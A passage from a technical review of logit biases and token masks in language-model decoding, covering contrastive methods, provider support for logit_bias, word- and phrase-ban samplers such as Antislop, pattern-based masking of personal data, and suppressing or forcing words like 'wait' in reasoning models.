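| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
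| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The bias shortened answers by 5% on Gemma and 8% on Llama. We can conclude little from the Qwen result, because the software limited answers to 1,024 tokens and an average of 1,018 means that nearly all of them reached that limit. LoRA shortened answers far more, although its average of 6 tokens on Gemma is only enough for an answer without working.

The reward for LoRA covered short answers only if they were correct, while the reward for the bias covered any short answer. The researchers then chose settings for the bias that kept accuracy on validation problems close to the original model's. As they lowered τ, answers at first became shorter with no loss of accuracy, but then the model began to stop too early.

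The vector for short answers lowered " Check" and other words that begin a verification. This may discourage the model from checking its work, a risk that also arises when developers penalise words such as "wait" in a model's reasoning. The token it raised most was "Personal", which has no obvious connection with concise mathematics. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to artefacts in the data. Anyone using a learned vector should read through its largest entries before deploying it.

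### Biases computed afresh at each step

A bias that depends on the prefix avoids the main limitation of a fixed vector, but it changes at every step, and the established methods use a second model to compute it.

DExperts, from 2021, uses two small helper models, one trained on the kind of text the developer wants and the other on the kind to avoid, such as toxic comments. At each step, the software subtracts the second helper's logits from the first's and adds a multiple of the result to the main model's logits. If both helpers gave the tomato plant's "shoot" the same logit, its bias would be zero.

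Contrastive decoding, from 2022, compares a large model with a small one from the same family. It favours tokens to which the large model gives a much higher probability than the small one does, on the theory that both models share faults, such as repetition, that are worse in the small one. The ratio of the two probabilities can mislead when both are tiny. A token with a probability of one in a million in the large model and one in a billion in the small one would get a boost of 6.9, though it is almost certainly wrong. The method therefore first discards tokens to which the large model gives a low probability, using the same test that min-p sampling later used.

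ARGS, from 2024, replaces the helper language model with a reward model, which scores text for how well it matches human preferences. The software appends each of the most likely candidates to the prefix, scores the result and adds a multiple of that score to the candidate's logit. With ten candidates per token, a 500-token reply requires 5,000 scores. Reward models usually learn from finished replies, so ARGS also has the problem of judging unfinished text.

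The size of the bias matters here as much as it does for a fixed bias. Controlled decoding multiplies a token's probability by exp(λV), which is equivalent to adding a bias of λV to its logit. With λ at 10, the biases for A and B in the earlier example differ by 5, which shifts the odds between them by a factor of 148, while the target distribution requires a factor of only 2.4. The correction would be far too strong even if the estimate of V were perfect.

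The helper can also be the main model with a different prompt. *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation* (Xia, 2025) uses this to reduce the influence of a passage that nudges the model towards a stereotype. At each step the model runs twice, once with the passage and once without. The software subtracts γ times the difference between the two sets of logits, then samples from the 20 tokens that ranked highest with the passage. A variant called Dynamic weights each token's difference by how closely the token's meaning relates to the passage. The table shows the percentage of each type of answer that Llama 3.1 8B gave on StereoSet, a test of 2,224 multiple-choice items.

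| Setting | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage | 61.5 | 36.5 | 1.7 |
| Without the passage | 18.5 | 77.3 | 4.2 |
| Plain method, γ = 1 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 9.6 |
| Plain method, γ = 1.5 | 20.1 | 63.3 | 15.1 |
| Plain method, γ = 2 | 16.5 | 61.4 | 19.5 |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4 | 68.4 | 7.6 |
| Dynamic, γ = 10 | 18.8 | 64.6 | 15.5 |
| Dynamic, γ = 20 | 16.6 | 57.6 | 23.6 |

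Both methods reduce stereotyped answers, but past a certain strength the share of anti-stereotyped answers also falls and the model picks the unrelated option more often. Xia concludes that the Dynamic variant is better. The table is less clear, because the two methods need different values of γ for the same effect. For example, the plain method at 1.5 and Dynamic at 10 produce similar rates of stereotyped answers, and their results in the other columns are nearly the same too.

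Xia's result with γ at 1 doesn't fit the formula. Subtracting the full difference leaves exactly the logits the model gives without the passage, so the share of stereotyped answers should be close to the 18.5% in the second row, but Xia reports 31.7%. Restricting the choice to 20 tokens could explain this only if it often removed one of the answer letters, so the experiment may have differed from the description in some other way.

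Deleting the passage beat every setting in the table on anti-stereotyped answers. The contrast requires running the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation, so it is worthwhile only when the passage also holds information the answer needs. Multiple-choice items can't measure how well that works in longer text. Applying such a contrast throughout a reply can also lower its quality, as it did in the CARE experiments.

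### What hosted models allow

Among hosted models, the newest offer less control over token scores than older ones did. Such control can also weaken a model's safeguards.

OpenAI offers a parameter called `logit_bias` in Chat Completions, the older of its two main interfaces for generating text. A request lists token numbers and gives each a bias from −100 to 100. According to OpenAI, values between −1 and 1 adjust how likely a token is, while −100 should ban it and 100 should force the model to choose it. A bias of 100 on a single token also overwhelms the end-of-text token, so the reply would repeat the chosen token until it reached the length limit. A developer can get a yes-or-no answer by giving both "yes" and "no" a bias of 100 and limiting the reply to one token. Because the biases are equal, the odds between the two tokens stay the same.

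Many recent models do not support the `logit_bias` parameter. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through Azure, lists it as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Microsoft's list of these models runs from o1 to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't make clear whether its latest models accept a logit bias. *Using GPT-6.2* instructs developers to leave out temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities, but it doesn't mention logit bias. *Using GPT-6* doesn't mention it either, and allows those other settings only with reasoning switched off, which is possible on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

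OpenAI is retiring some of its models without a reasoning stage. Its *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are still on the company's model list with no shutdown date, so they are probably the safest choice for an application that relies on biases. OpenAI's instructions for logit bias cover only the Chat Completions interface, but its *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends the newer Responses interface for all new projects.

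A short test shows whether a particular model supports the logit bias parameter. In OpenAI's example, the model has to finish "Once upon a" with a bias of −100 on "time", with and without a leading space. A model that doesn't support the parameter should either return an error or write "time" anyway.

These restrictions also limit where developers can use a learned vector. Cohen and colleagues' method requires token probabilities as well as biases, and GPT-6.2 doesn't supply them. The researchers designed the method for models behind a paid interface but tested it on open models running in vLLM.

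Support for logit bias varies among other providers. The Gemini interface evidently lacked the parameter at the time of *We need a logit_bias parameter*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum in which someone promised a developer using the Gemini models to pass the idea on as a feature request. Cohen and colleagues list several alternatives that document the parameter, including the hosting service Fireworks AI and two programs for running open models, SGLang and LM Studio.

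## Banning words and phrases

A logit bias or mask acts on tokens, which rarely match words one to one. The same word can appear as any of several single tokens or as a sequence of smaller ones, and those smaller tokens also occur in words that nobody wants to ban. Banning too few tokens therefore lets the word through in another form, and banning too many damages the rest of the text.

### One word, many tokens

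An older version of OpenAI's "Once upon a" example bans GPT-3.5 Turbo from using "time", with or without a leading space. The model continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Banning these two forms was enough because the sentence calls for a lower-case word. Elsewhere the model could also write "Time" or "TIME", with or without a leading space, so there would be six forms to ban.

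*Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes how the text adventure AI Dungeon let players ban words from their stories. In its example, the developers ask GPT-3 for the capital of France and put a negative bias on " Paris" and on " par", presumably because lower-case " paris" starts with that token. GPT-3 then answers "France is a country". At the time, a request could bias at most 300 tokens, enough for 50 words with six forms each.

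Even banning six vocabulary entries doesn't fully block a word, because the model can still spell it with shorter tokens. A word of n letters has n − 1 gaps between letters, and each gap can be a token boundary or not, so there are up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the word. "Cat" has up to 4 splits and "unbelievable" up to 2,048, although no vocabulary contains all the fragments needed for every split.

Models sometimes split a word into unusual tokens. Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models from four families to replace bracketed words in news articles, in more than 11,000 trials. In some trials the model returned the same word in different tokens. "Unbelievable", normally a single token, came back as "un", "bel" and "ievable", and "HIV" as "H" and "IV". Some other differences are weaker evidence, because a word that changed only by gaining a leading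 space may just have lost the bracket in front of it.

That experiment involved no bans. Banning a word's usual token makes the unusual splits more likely, because the banned token's probability passes to all the remaining tokens, including the fragments.

### What a broad ban removes

The opposite error is to ban a token that other words share. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the first token to block "catatonic" also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token.

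In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens such a ban can block. They had language models play Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using certain forbidden words, with 194 Italian cards. For each forbidden word, the software took the stem and masked every token that started with the stem or that the stem started with. With Gemma 3 4B, this removed an average of 469 tokens per card from a vocabulary of 262,145.

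One card did much worse. Its target is "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden list includes the phrase "per la miseria". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as separate forbidden words and masked 2,171 tokens, including "permitting" and "larghezza", the Italian for "width". The masked tokens make up less than 1% of the vocabulary but include two of the most common words in Italian, so their number is a poor measure of the damage.

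### Blocking only the end of a phrase

A more precise method masks a token only when it would complete a banned phrase. The software stores the phrases in a trie, a tree in which each branch spells out one phrase token by token, and tracks how far the text has advanced along each branch as the model writes. To stop "catatonic", for example, it blocks the token "atonic" only directly after "cat".

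By the time the mask blocks the last token of a banned phrase, the model has already written the beginning. Suppose the phrase is "voice barely above a whisper", and after "voice barely above a" the model gives " whisper" a probability of .98. Masking that token redistributes its probability among tokens that together had .02, and few words other than "murmur" would fit. The problem is worse in the middle of a word. If the model has written "The patient was cat" and "atonic" is blocked, hardly any token gives a sensible sentence.

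In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) blocked models' preferred tokens either at the start of words or inside them, on 100 school mathematics questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 81% correctly when the blocks were at the start of words, but only 1% when they were inside words. Models from three other families scored between 1% and 5% with blocks inside words. A list of banned phrases intervenes far less often, so it would do less damage, but the difference is still a good reason to make a ban take effect at the start of a word.

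*Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) also compared the two kinds of token ban, in translation from English into Czech. Both versions subtracted a penalty from the scores of banned words. One penalised every fragment of a banned word wherever it occurred, and the other penalised only the fragment that would complete the word. The two tasks were to correct a translation by banning the words that did not appear in a human reference, and to paraphrase a translation by banning nearly all its content words. The table compares settings that let through a similar share of banned words. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 46.5 without any ban.

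| Task | Fragments penalised | Banned words that still appeared | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | All | 30% | 47.1 |
| Correction | Completing one only | 33% | 49.4 |
| Paraphrase | All | 32% | 32.5 |
| Paraphrase | Completing one only | 30% | 26.8 |

Jon and colleagues prefer the version that waits for the completing fragment. Their results support this for corrections and light paraphrasing, where it scored about the same as the cruder ban or slightly better. For heavy paraphrasing, the cruder ban did better. Stranded half-words might explain this, since banning nearly every content word gives the model many chances to start a word it can't finish. The test set had only 50 sentences, so small differences mean little.

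### Waiting for the whole phrase

The sampler that Paech and colleagues built avoids both problems by letting the model finish the phrase and then taking it back. They designed it to remove "slop", the words and phrases that language models overuse. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. The sampler works as follows:

1. The software stores each token with the probabilities at that step, and searches the text for banned patterns as it grows.
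2. When a complete pattern appears, the software goes back to the pattern's first token. (What it has to restore at that point is a matter for a later section.)
3. It multiplies the probability of that token by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1.
4. It applies a min-p filter and draws again.

Because the search covers text rather than tokens, it finds a banned word regardless of how the model split or capitalised it. It matches only whole words, so a ban on "cat" does not affect "cation". The penalty on the first token applies only at the position where the pattern began, so a ban on "catatonic" penalises the token "cat" only where the model has just written "catatonic".

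Searching the text also makes it possible to ban patterns whose wording varies. Some models habitually write "It's not X, it's Y", where X and Y can be anything, so no list of tokens could describe the pattern. Paech and colleagues searched for it with regular expressions, which are search patterns that allow for variable parts. This removed the construction completely from text by Qwen3 4B, which otherwise overused it.

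### Soft bans

Multiplying a token's probability by 10^(−10s) before rescaling is the same as adding a bias of −23s to its logit, at one position only. At full strength (s = 1), this divides the probability by ten billion. At lower strengths the ban is soft, so the word can return if the model has no good alternative.

The researchers illustrate this with the word "tapestry", a strength of 0.2 and a min-p setting of 0.1. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model begins "The art of Tapestry". "Tapestry" has a probability of .99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has .0005. The sampler goes back and divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to .0099. "Mural" is still about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", below the 10% that min-p requires, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left and the sampler picks it again.

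Without a further rule, the software would now repeatedly find the banned word, go back and pick the same token. To prevent this loop, it marks this occurrence and ignores it in later checks, so the banned word stays in the text.

Applying the formula to the same example at other strengths shows how quickly a soft ban becomes a hard one.

| Strength s | Probability divided by | New value for "Tapestry" | Does "Tapestry" pass min-p? | Does "Mural" pass min-p? |
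|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | .0099 | Yes | No |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | .00099 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | .000099 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 100,000 | .0000099 | No | Yes |

The two words compete only at ban strengths between about 0.23 and 0.43. Below that range the ban has no effect here, and at higher strengths the banned word cannot return, even though the user asked for an essay about it.

Paech and colleagues recommend a strength of 0.4. In their tests, this setting removed about 90% of banned phrases from ordinary stories but fully allowed them when the prompt asked for a story containing the phrase exactly three times. In the tapestry example, it would let the word through at most about one time in six. The test phrases were presumably more predictable than "Tapestry" because the prompt spelled them out, so a user who only implies a banned word may not get it.

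### Quality and speed

The main comparison used Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. The model wrote 1,000 pieces of fiction in each condition, and GPT-5 graded them on qualities such as coherence, grammar and repetition. The average score without any ban was 67.8 out of 100.

Banning tokens with a bias of −100 lowered the score to 28 at 8,000 patterns and produced severe repetition, misspellings and incoherent passages. The researchers consider the method unusable even at 2,000 patterns. This is because banning the first tokens of phrases that models overuse, such as "took a deep breath" and "one last time", would remove "took" and "one" from the model's vocabulary.

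The Antislop sampler removed every banned pattern at all three list lengths and scored above the unrestricted model. These results come from creative writing only, and no human graded the texts. The removal rate also covers only patterns on the list, so replacing an old cliché with a new one would still count as a success.

The sampler slows generation. On one Nvidia H100 processor, it reduced throughput by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000, so the same text took about three times as long with the shorter list and 25 times as long with the longer one. These are worst cases, since few applications need thousands of bans. The version tested also generated text in chunks and searched only after each chunk, so it threw away more text than necessary. The slowdown comes mainly from going back, which can happen hundreds of times in one output with a long list. A short list of rare phrases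 should slow generation much less.

Developers who can retrain the model can also train it to avoid the patterns. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example made up of the rejected token and the alternatives that passed min-p. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma on these examples. Without any rollback during generation, the trained model produced 83% to 92% fewer of the patterns, depending on the length of the list, and its quality score stayed within about a point of the original.

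### Masking personal data by pattern

Unlike clichés, personal data such as card numbers and email addresses cannot be listed in advance, but they have recognisable formats. *Constrained Decoding for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, uses these formats to build a mask. The software searches a moving window of recent text for the beginnings of email addresses, US social security numbers, IP addresses and card numbers. When it finds one, it masks the tokens that would continue it.

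The paper tests this on artificial data with 14 types of personal information. Some prompts give the true beginning of a record and ask the model to complete it, while others ask for the information in a different context or in the format of a database record. The paper reports a substantial reduction in leaks and a competitive delay. Filters that run on finished text can leave the data visible while a reply is streaming. A mask prevents this, as would holding text back from the user until it has passed a check.

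A mask has to block a social security number earlier than a banned phrase. Part of a cliché is harmless, but if the mask blocked only the last of the nine digits, a reader would see the other eight and have only ten possibilities to try. The mask therefore has to act on an incomplete match, when it is less clear what the digits represent. Blocking all digits after "123-45-" would protect a social security number, but it would also cut off a part number that begins the same way.

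The paper describes its privacy guarantee as provable, but the guarantee can cover only text that fits one of the patterns. An address written as "anna at example dot com" may not fit, and people's names have no fixed format. Pattern matching also can't distinguish a leaked email address from a company's public one, or from one the user has just typed and wants in a draft letter.

### How banned words come back

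The simplest ways round a ban are to use a different spelling or grammatical form of the same word. Jon and colleagues found that their translation models did this. It is easy in Czech because nouns and verbs have many endings, and some words have two accepted spellings. For example, "discussion" as the object of a sentence can be either "diskusi" or "diskuzi", so a ban on one does not block the other. Training the translation model on word stems instead of exact forms reduced the problem, but many banned words still appeared.

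In the Taboo experiment, the software compared stems from the start. With only an instruction in the prompt, about 7% of Gemma's descriptions broke the ban. Neither of the two generation-time methods let Gemma use a forbidden word or a related form. One was the broad mask from the accipicchia card. The other resembled Antislop. It waited for a complete word and compared its stem with the forbidden ones. If it found a match, it went back and blocked the word's first token at that position.

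When the Italian words were blocked, the models sometimes switched languages. In the sample that people read, about 6% of descriptions written under the two generation-time methods switched from Italian, most often to English, French or Spanish. This did not happen with the prompt instruction. Switching languages satisfies the ban because a list of Italian stems does not cover English synonyms.

Another way around the ban was to say the target word itself, which players must not do, but which was not on the forbidden list. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b said it in 4% of descriptions without any ban, and in 12% when the software checked each word and went back if it was forbidden. The forbidden words are the most natural ones for describing the target, so without them the model used the target word more often.

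A developer who bans a word usually hopes the model will use a synonym. OpenAI suggests that a model with "pot" banned might recommend a saucepan for making soup. Substitutes for clichés are less welcome, because they can become clichés too. Antislop's settings file therefore includes extra rounds that "catch slop that emerges after the initial set is banned".

### Banning a word does not ban its meaning

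Taboo is a good test of whether banning words hides the meaning, because the forbidden words are the ones most closely tied to the idea the player has to convey. Candussio and colleagues had eight people read the models' descriptions and guess the target. They were right 38% of the time when software had enforced the ban, and 23% when only the prompt had. The samples were small, but the stricter enforcement did not hide the meaning. The researchers suggest that models that are only told to avoid words become overcautious and write vague descriptions, while a mask pushes them towards a precise paraphrase.

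People playing by the same rules did far better. Other people guessed the target from 85% of their carefully written descriptions and 95% of their spontaneous ones. The models' lower scores are therefore due more to their weaker play than to the ban's effectiveness. A more capable model would probably convey more of the forbidden idea under the same mask.

The researchers also tried to suppress the idea behind each forbidden word. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the feature most active for each word, then pushed Gemma's internal state away from those features while it wrote. This worked worse than any other method. Gemma still used a forbidden word exactly as listed in 31% of descriptions, and 45% of the descriptions that people read had switched to another language.

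A word list is useful when a developer objects to particular words, such as a competitor's name or a worn-out phrase. It can't keep a model from giving dangerous instructions, because the model can phrase them differently. Blocking those instructions requires a detector that judges meaning, such as the classifiers for streamed text.

### When no other word will do

Some words have no substitute. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) starts with a prompt that asks for the capital of France but forbids the word "Paris". Models often answer "Paris" anyway. In such cases, the instruction lowers the word's probability only slightly or not at all. A mask would block the word, but it can't supply an acceptable answer, as GPT-3's output "France is a country" shows.

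The effect on longer answers depends heavily on the model. Kamijo and colleagues blocked the single most likely token whenever a model was about to start a new word, and retested it on mathematics problems it had solved without the block. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5 32B still solved 93% of them, while the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B solved 16%. Llama's failures were rarely arithmetic slips. In one case it kept listing ways to write 216, as 200+16, then 200+10+6, then 200+10+5+1, until it reached the length limit.

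Programming code offers even fewer alternatives to a blocked word. On a test of writing Python functions, the same kind of block reduced every model's score to zero or almost zero, because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as `def`, `return` or `for`. Since `return` and `for` are also ordinary English words, a developer who bans "return" to improve an assistant's prose should switch the ban off whenever the assistant writes code.

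## Suppressing hesitation and topic-switching words in a model's reasoning

Banning a word can change how a model solves a problem, as well as how its text reads. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often using thousands of tokens. In that working, "Wait" often introduces a re-check, and "Alternatively" often introduces a new approach. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) that a model's internal state just before "wait" helps determine whether the model starts again, recalls a fact, expresses uncertainty or double-checks.

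A bias or mask on these words therefore changes how long the model works and how many approaches it tries. Suppressing them could save much of that work. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) found that in correct answers by the open model Qwen3-32B, 32% to 69% of the working came after the right answer had first appeared. Using one of these words also makes more of them likely. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that in a small model, inserting one "wait" made another about a hundred times as likely at the positions that followed.

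### CALM: suppressing re-checks once the answer settles

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, suppress these words only when the model seems to have settled on an answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The software divides the working into steps at blank lines, merging short paragraphs into steps of roughly 200 to 1,000 characters.
2. After each step, it copies the text so far, appends "The final answer is" and lets the model complete the sentence. It records this trial answer and discards the copy, so the real working is unaffected.
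3. When four trial answers in a row agree, at step 10 or later, it treats the answer as settled.
4. From the next step until the working ends, it suppresses "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm".

The list covers 60 written forms, including variants with capitals or leading spaces and "Hmm" with up to 12 m's. If a form takes several tokens, the software acts only on the token that would complete it.

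The hard version of CALM sets the logit of such a token to minus infinity. The soft version adds a bias of

−10 × (1 − ρᶜ),

where c is the number of listed words the model has written since the trial answers agreed and ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. The bias starts at zero and approaches −10 as the words accumulate. At a temperature of 1, a bias of −10 multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045. That limit is a long way off, however. With ρ at 0.98, the best value in the researchers' tests, the bias is only −1.8 after ten listed words and −8.7 after a hundred.

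Stopping the model as soon as its trial answers agree would save more tokens but lower accuracy. On 633 olympiad problems where a 7B model's trial answers agreed, the agreed answer was right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the final answer when the model continued normally. Suppressing the three words kept accuracy close to 56.4% and removed 19.9% of the tokens written after agreement.

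The main experiments used four models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, with the change in length in brackets.

| Model | Original | Soft CALM | Hard CALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6% | 66.5% (−21%) | 65.7% (−25%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.6% | 72.8% (−14%) | 72.1% (−19%) |
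| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.2% | 72.9% (−18%) | 73.2% (−22%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.0% | 49.9% (−18%) | 50.2% (−21%) |

The reductions in length are consistent, at 14% to 19% on six further models. The gains in accuracy are much less certain, because the average gives each benchmark equal weight whatever its size. Nearly all of the 7B model's gain with the hard version comes from AIME 2025, a US competition set of 30 problems, where it got five more answers right out of 90. With the hard version, the Llama model's average on the four mathematics sets fell by 1.9 points, but a gain on GPQA offset the loss. The original model had scored only 16.5% on GPQA, worse than guessing among four options, so something other than excessive re-checking was probably wrong.

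Words that carry an argument forward are poor candidates for suppression. On 500 problems from MATH, hard-masking the three words cut the 7B model's average answer from 3,847 tokens to 2,843 and left accuracy at 92.3%. Adding "So", "But", "Therefore", "However" and "Maybe" to the list lowered accuracy to 90.1% and raised the average length to 3,316 tokens. Masking "Therefore" alone made answers longer than they were with no mask.

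### Penalising a change of approach

An earlier method discourages switching between approaches. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning models often abandon a promising idea too soon. Their thought-switching penalty subtracts α from the logits of words such as "alternatively" for the first β tokens of each new approach. They chose α = 3 and β = 600 using earlier AIME problems, then sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024.

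| Model | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words without | Switching words with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 | 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, but not in proportion to the fall in switching. QwQ gained the most while switching only slightly less, and DeepSeek-R1 gained one point while switching less than half as often, so reduced switching may not fully explain the gains. With an instruction in the prompt to finish every idea, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 72.4%.

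The evidence that models abandon good ideas is also weaker than it looks. Using two judge models, the researchers report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer. In a test, these judges wrongly accepted about 18% of bad approaches. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten approaches, all bad, would have an 87% chance of appearing to contain a good one.

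A later paper, *SmartSwitch* (2025), also finds that hasty switching is more common in wrong answers and on harder problems. It treats switching as harmful only when it is premature and frequent, which fits a temporary penalty on switching words better than a permanent ban.

### Removing reflection words from the start

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents NoWait, a method that bans 17 words, including "wait", "but", "check", "maybe" and "again", from the first token onward. The researchers searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, then removed accidental matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh".

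On AIME 2025, the ban raised QwQ-32B's score from 66.7% to 68.0% with 31% fewer tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 3.3 points with 23% fewer tokens, but Qwen3-32B lost 2.2 points with 14% fewer.

Luo and Chen did not reproduce the Qwen3-32B result when they reran the ban in October 2026. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72.2% to 57.8%, or 13 fewer correct answers out of 90. Across seven benchmarks, the ban lowered scores by 2.7 points and reduced token use by 20%. It is unclear why the results differ. Luo and Chen blocked only single-token forms of the 17 words, so their list was probably no broader than the original.

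Results on small models are mixed. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, a penalty on eight such words shortened a 1.5B model's answers by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) masked a longer list that included "we" and "let". On AIME 2024, a 7B model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 23.4%, while a 1.5B model's fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. Their software cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, though the same 7B model averaged about 15,000 tokens on AIME 2025 in the CALM experiments. Some of the 7B model's gain may therefore come from finishing before the limit.

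### Forcing the model to continue

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did the opposite. They trained an open 32B model on 1,000 worked examples, then kept it from ending its reasoning too early. Whenever the model was about to stop, the software masked the end-of-reasoning token and appended "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it recounted and found three.

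Forcing the model to continue reasoning raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems, with one greedy answer to each. The improvement levelled off at six forced continuations, and blocking the end of the reasoning too often could send the model into a loop.

The added word affected the scores, as did the mask. When the software blocked the end of the reasoning twice without adding a word, the score on 500 MATH problems fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. With "Wait" or "Hmm" added, it stayed at 93.0%. Only "Wait" improved the AIME score, by one problem.

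*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found that appending "Wait" can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged, because models often switch back and forth between answers. It attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning to the other half of the method, which cuts reasoning off at a maximum length and so lowers scores when that maximum is small.

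### Why suppressing and forcing can both help

A re-check can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, f the share of those that a re-check fixes, and g the share of right answers that it spoils. Forcing a re-check on every answer changes accuracy by

w × f − (1 − w) × g.

Suppose re-checking fixes 15% of wrong answers. If half of all answers are wrong, re-checking raises accuracy as long as it changes fewer than 15% of the right ones to wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, that limit falls to 1.7%. The s1 results fit this pattern. Accuracy rose on AIME, where the model got half the problems wrong, but hardly rose on MATH, where it got 7% wrong.

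The figure of 15% comes from Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They took failed solutions from two models that had no reasoning training, cut them off partway and inserted a short expression of doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?". About 15% then reached the right answer. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), appending "Wait" raised the rate at which such models corrected errors in their own text from 18% to 80% on one set of school mathematics problems. Both experiments used only text that contained an error, so a re-check could not spoil a right answer, as it usually could in ordinary use. When Kim and colleagues examined doubts that reasoning models expressed unprompted, with no visible error, only about a quarter came when the model was on a wrong path.

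Timing explains much of the remaining conflict. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes between uses of "wait" before and after a jump in the model's confidence in its answer. The earlier ones tend to extend or revise the reasoning, while the later ones mostly double-check a result. NoWait removes both kinds, but CALM acts only after the trial answers agree.

Two comparisons support this explanation. Kim and colleagues banned nine words of doubt throughout the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 32B, and performance dropped by around 10%. With CALM, the same two models lost almost no performance, although CALM also banned fewer words.

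In the other comparison, Luo and Chen tested a bias that depends on the context. It works like DExperts, but one much smaller model serves as both helpers. The small model is the helper to follow when told to be brief and the helper to avoid when told to double-check everything. The two instructions lead to different predictions mainly after an answer has appeared, so the bias is strongest there. On Qwen3-32B, the bias shortened the reasoning by 31% across seven benchmarks and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On AIME 2025, where the word ban had lowered accuracy by 14.4 points, this bias left it unchanged.

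How a model was trained probably matters less than NoWait's results suggested. Wang, Feng and colleagues found losses of more than 12 points on AIME 2025 in smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned from the output of larger ones. They concluded that such models depend on reflection words, while models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Qwen3-32B, do not. But Luo and Chen found a similar loss in Qwen3-32B when they reran the experiment.

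### Signs that suppression has cut useful checks

One warning sign is that the word ban hurt the model Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking most on the visual test set where it already scored lowest. On that set, EMMA-mini, the ban shortened answers by 60% and lowered the score by 7.3 points. On the other three sets, the score fell by between 1.8 and 2.5 points.

Average accuracy can hide such damage, so Liu and colleagues also counted problems that the model solved normally but missed with an intervention. CALM had the lowest rate of these among the methods they compared. However, sampling alone also turns some right answers into wrong ones. If a model solves a problem half the time, it will be right on one ordinary run and wrong on the next in a quarter of cases. A developer should therefore compare the count with the number of problems that the model solves on one run without suppression but misses on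 a second.

Trial answers test this more directly because they show whether the model still corrects itself after suppression begins. On the olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 46% to roughly the normal level even with the three words masked, so the model evidently still made most of its useful corrections.

### The same doubt in other words

Models often paraphrase banned hesitation words, as they do other banned words. When Kim and colleagues blocked nine words, "Wait, let me check" became "But hold on, let me", and "Perhaps" became "It's possible that". When Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng masked a model's hesitation words, it still wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding" and went back to the problem. According to a judge model, the 7B model stopped checking under the mask in almost none of its answers to school mathematics problems. How often "wait" appears is therefore a poor measure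 of how much a model checks.

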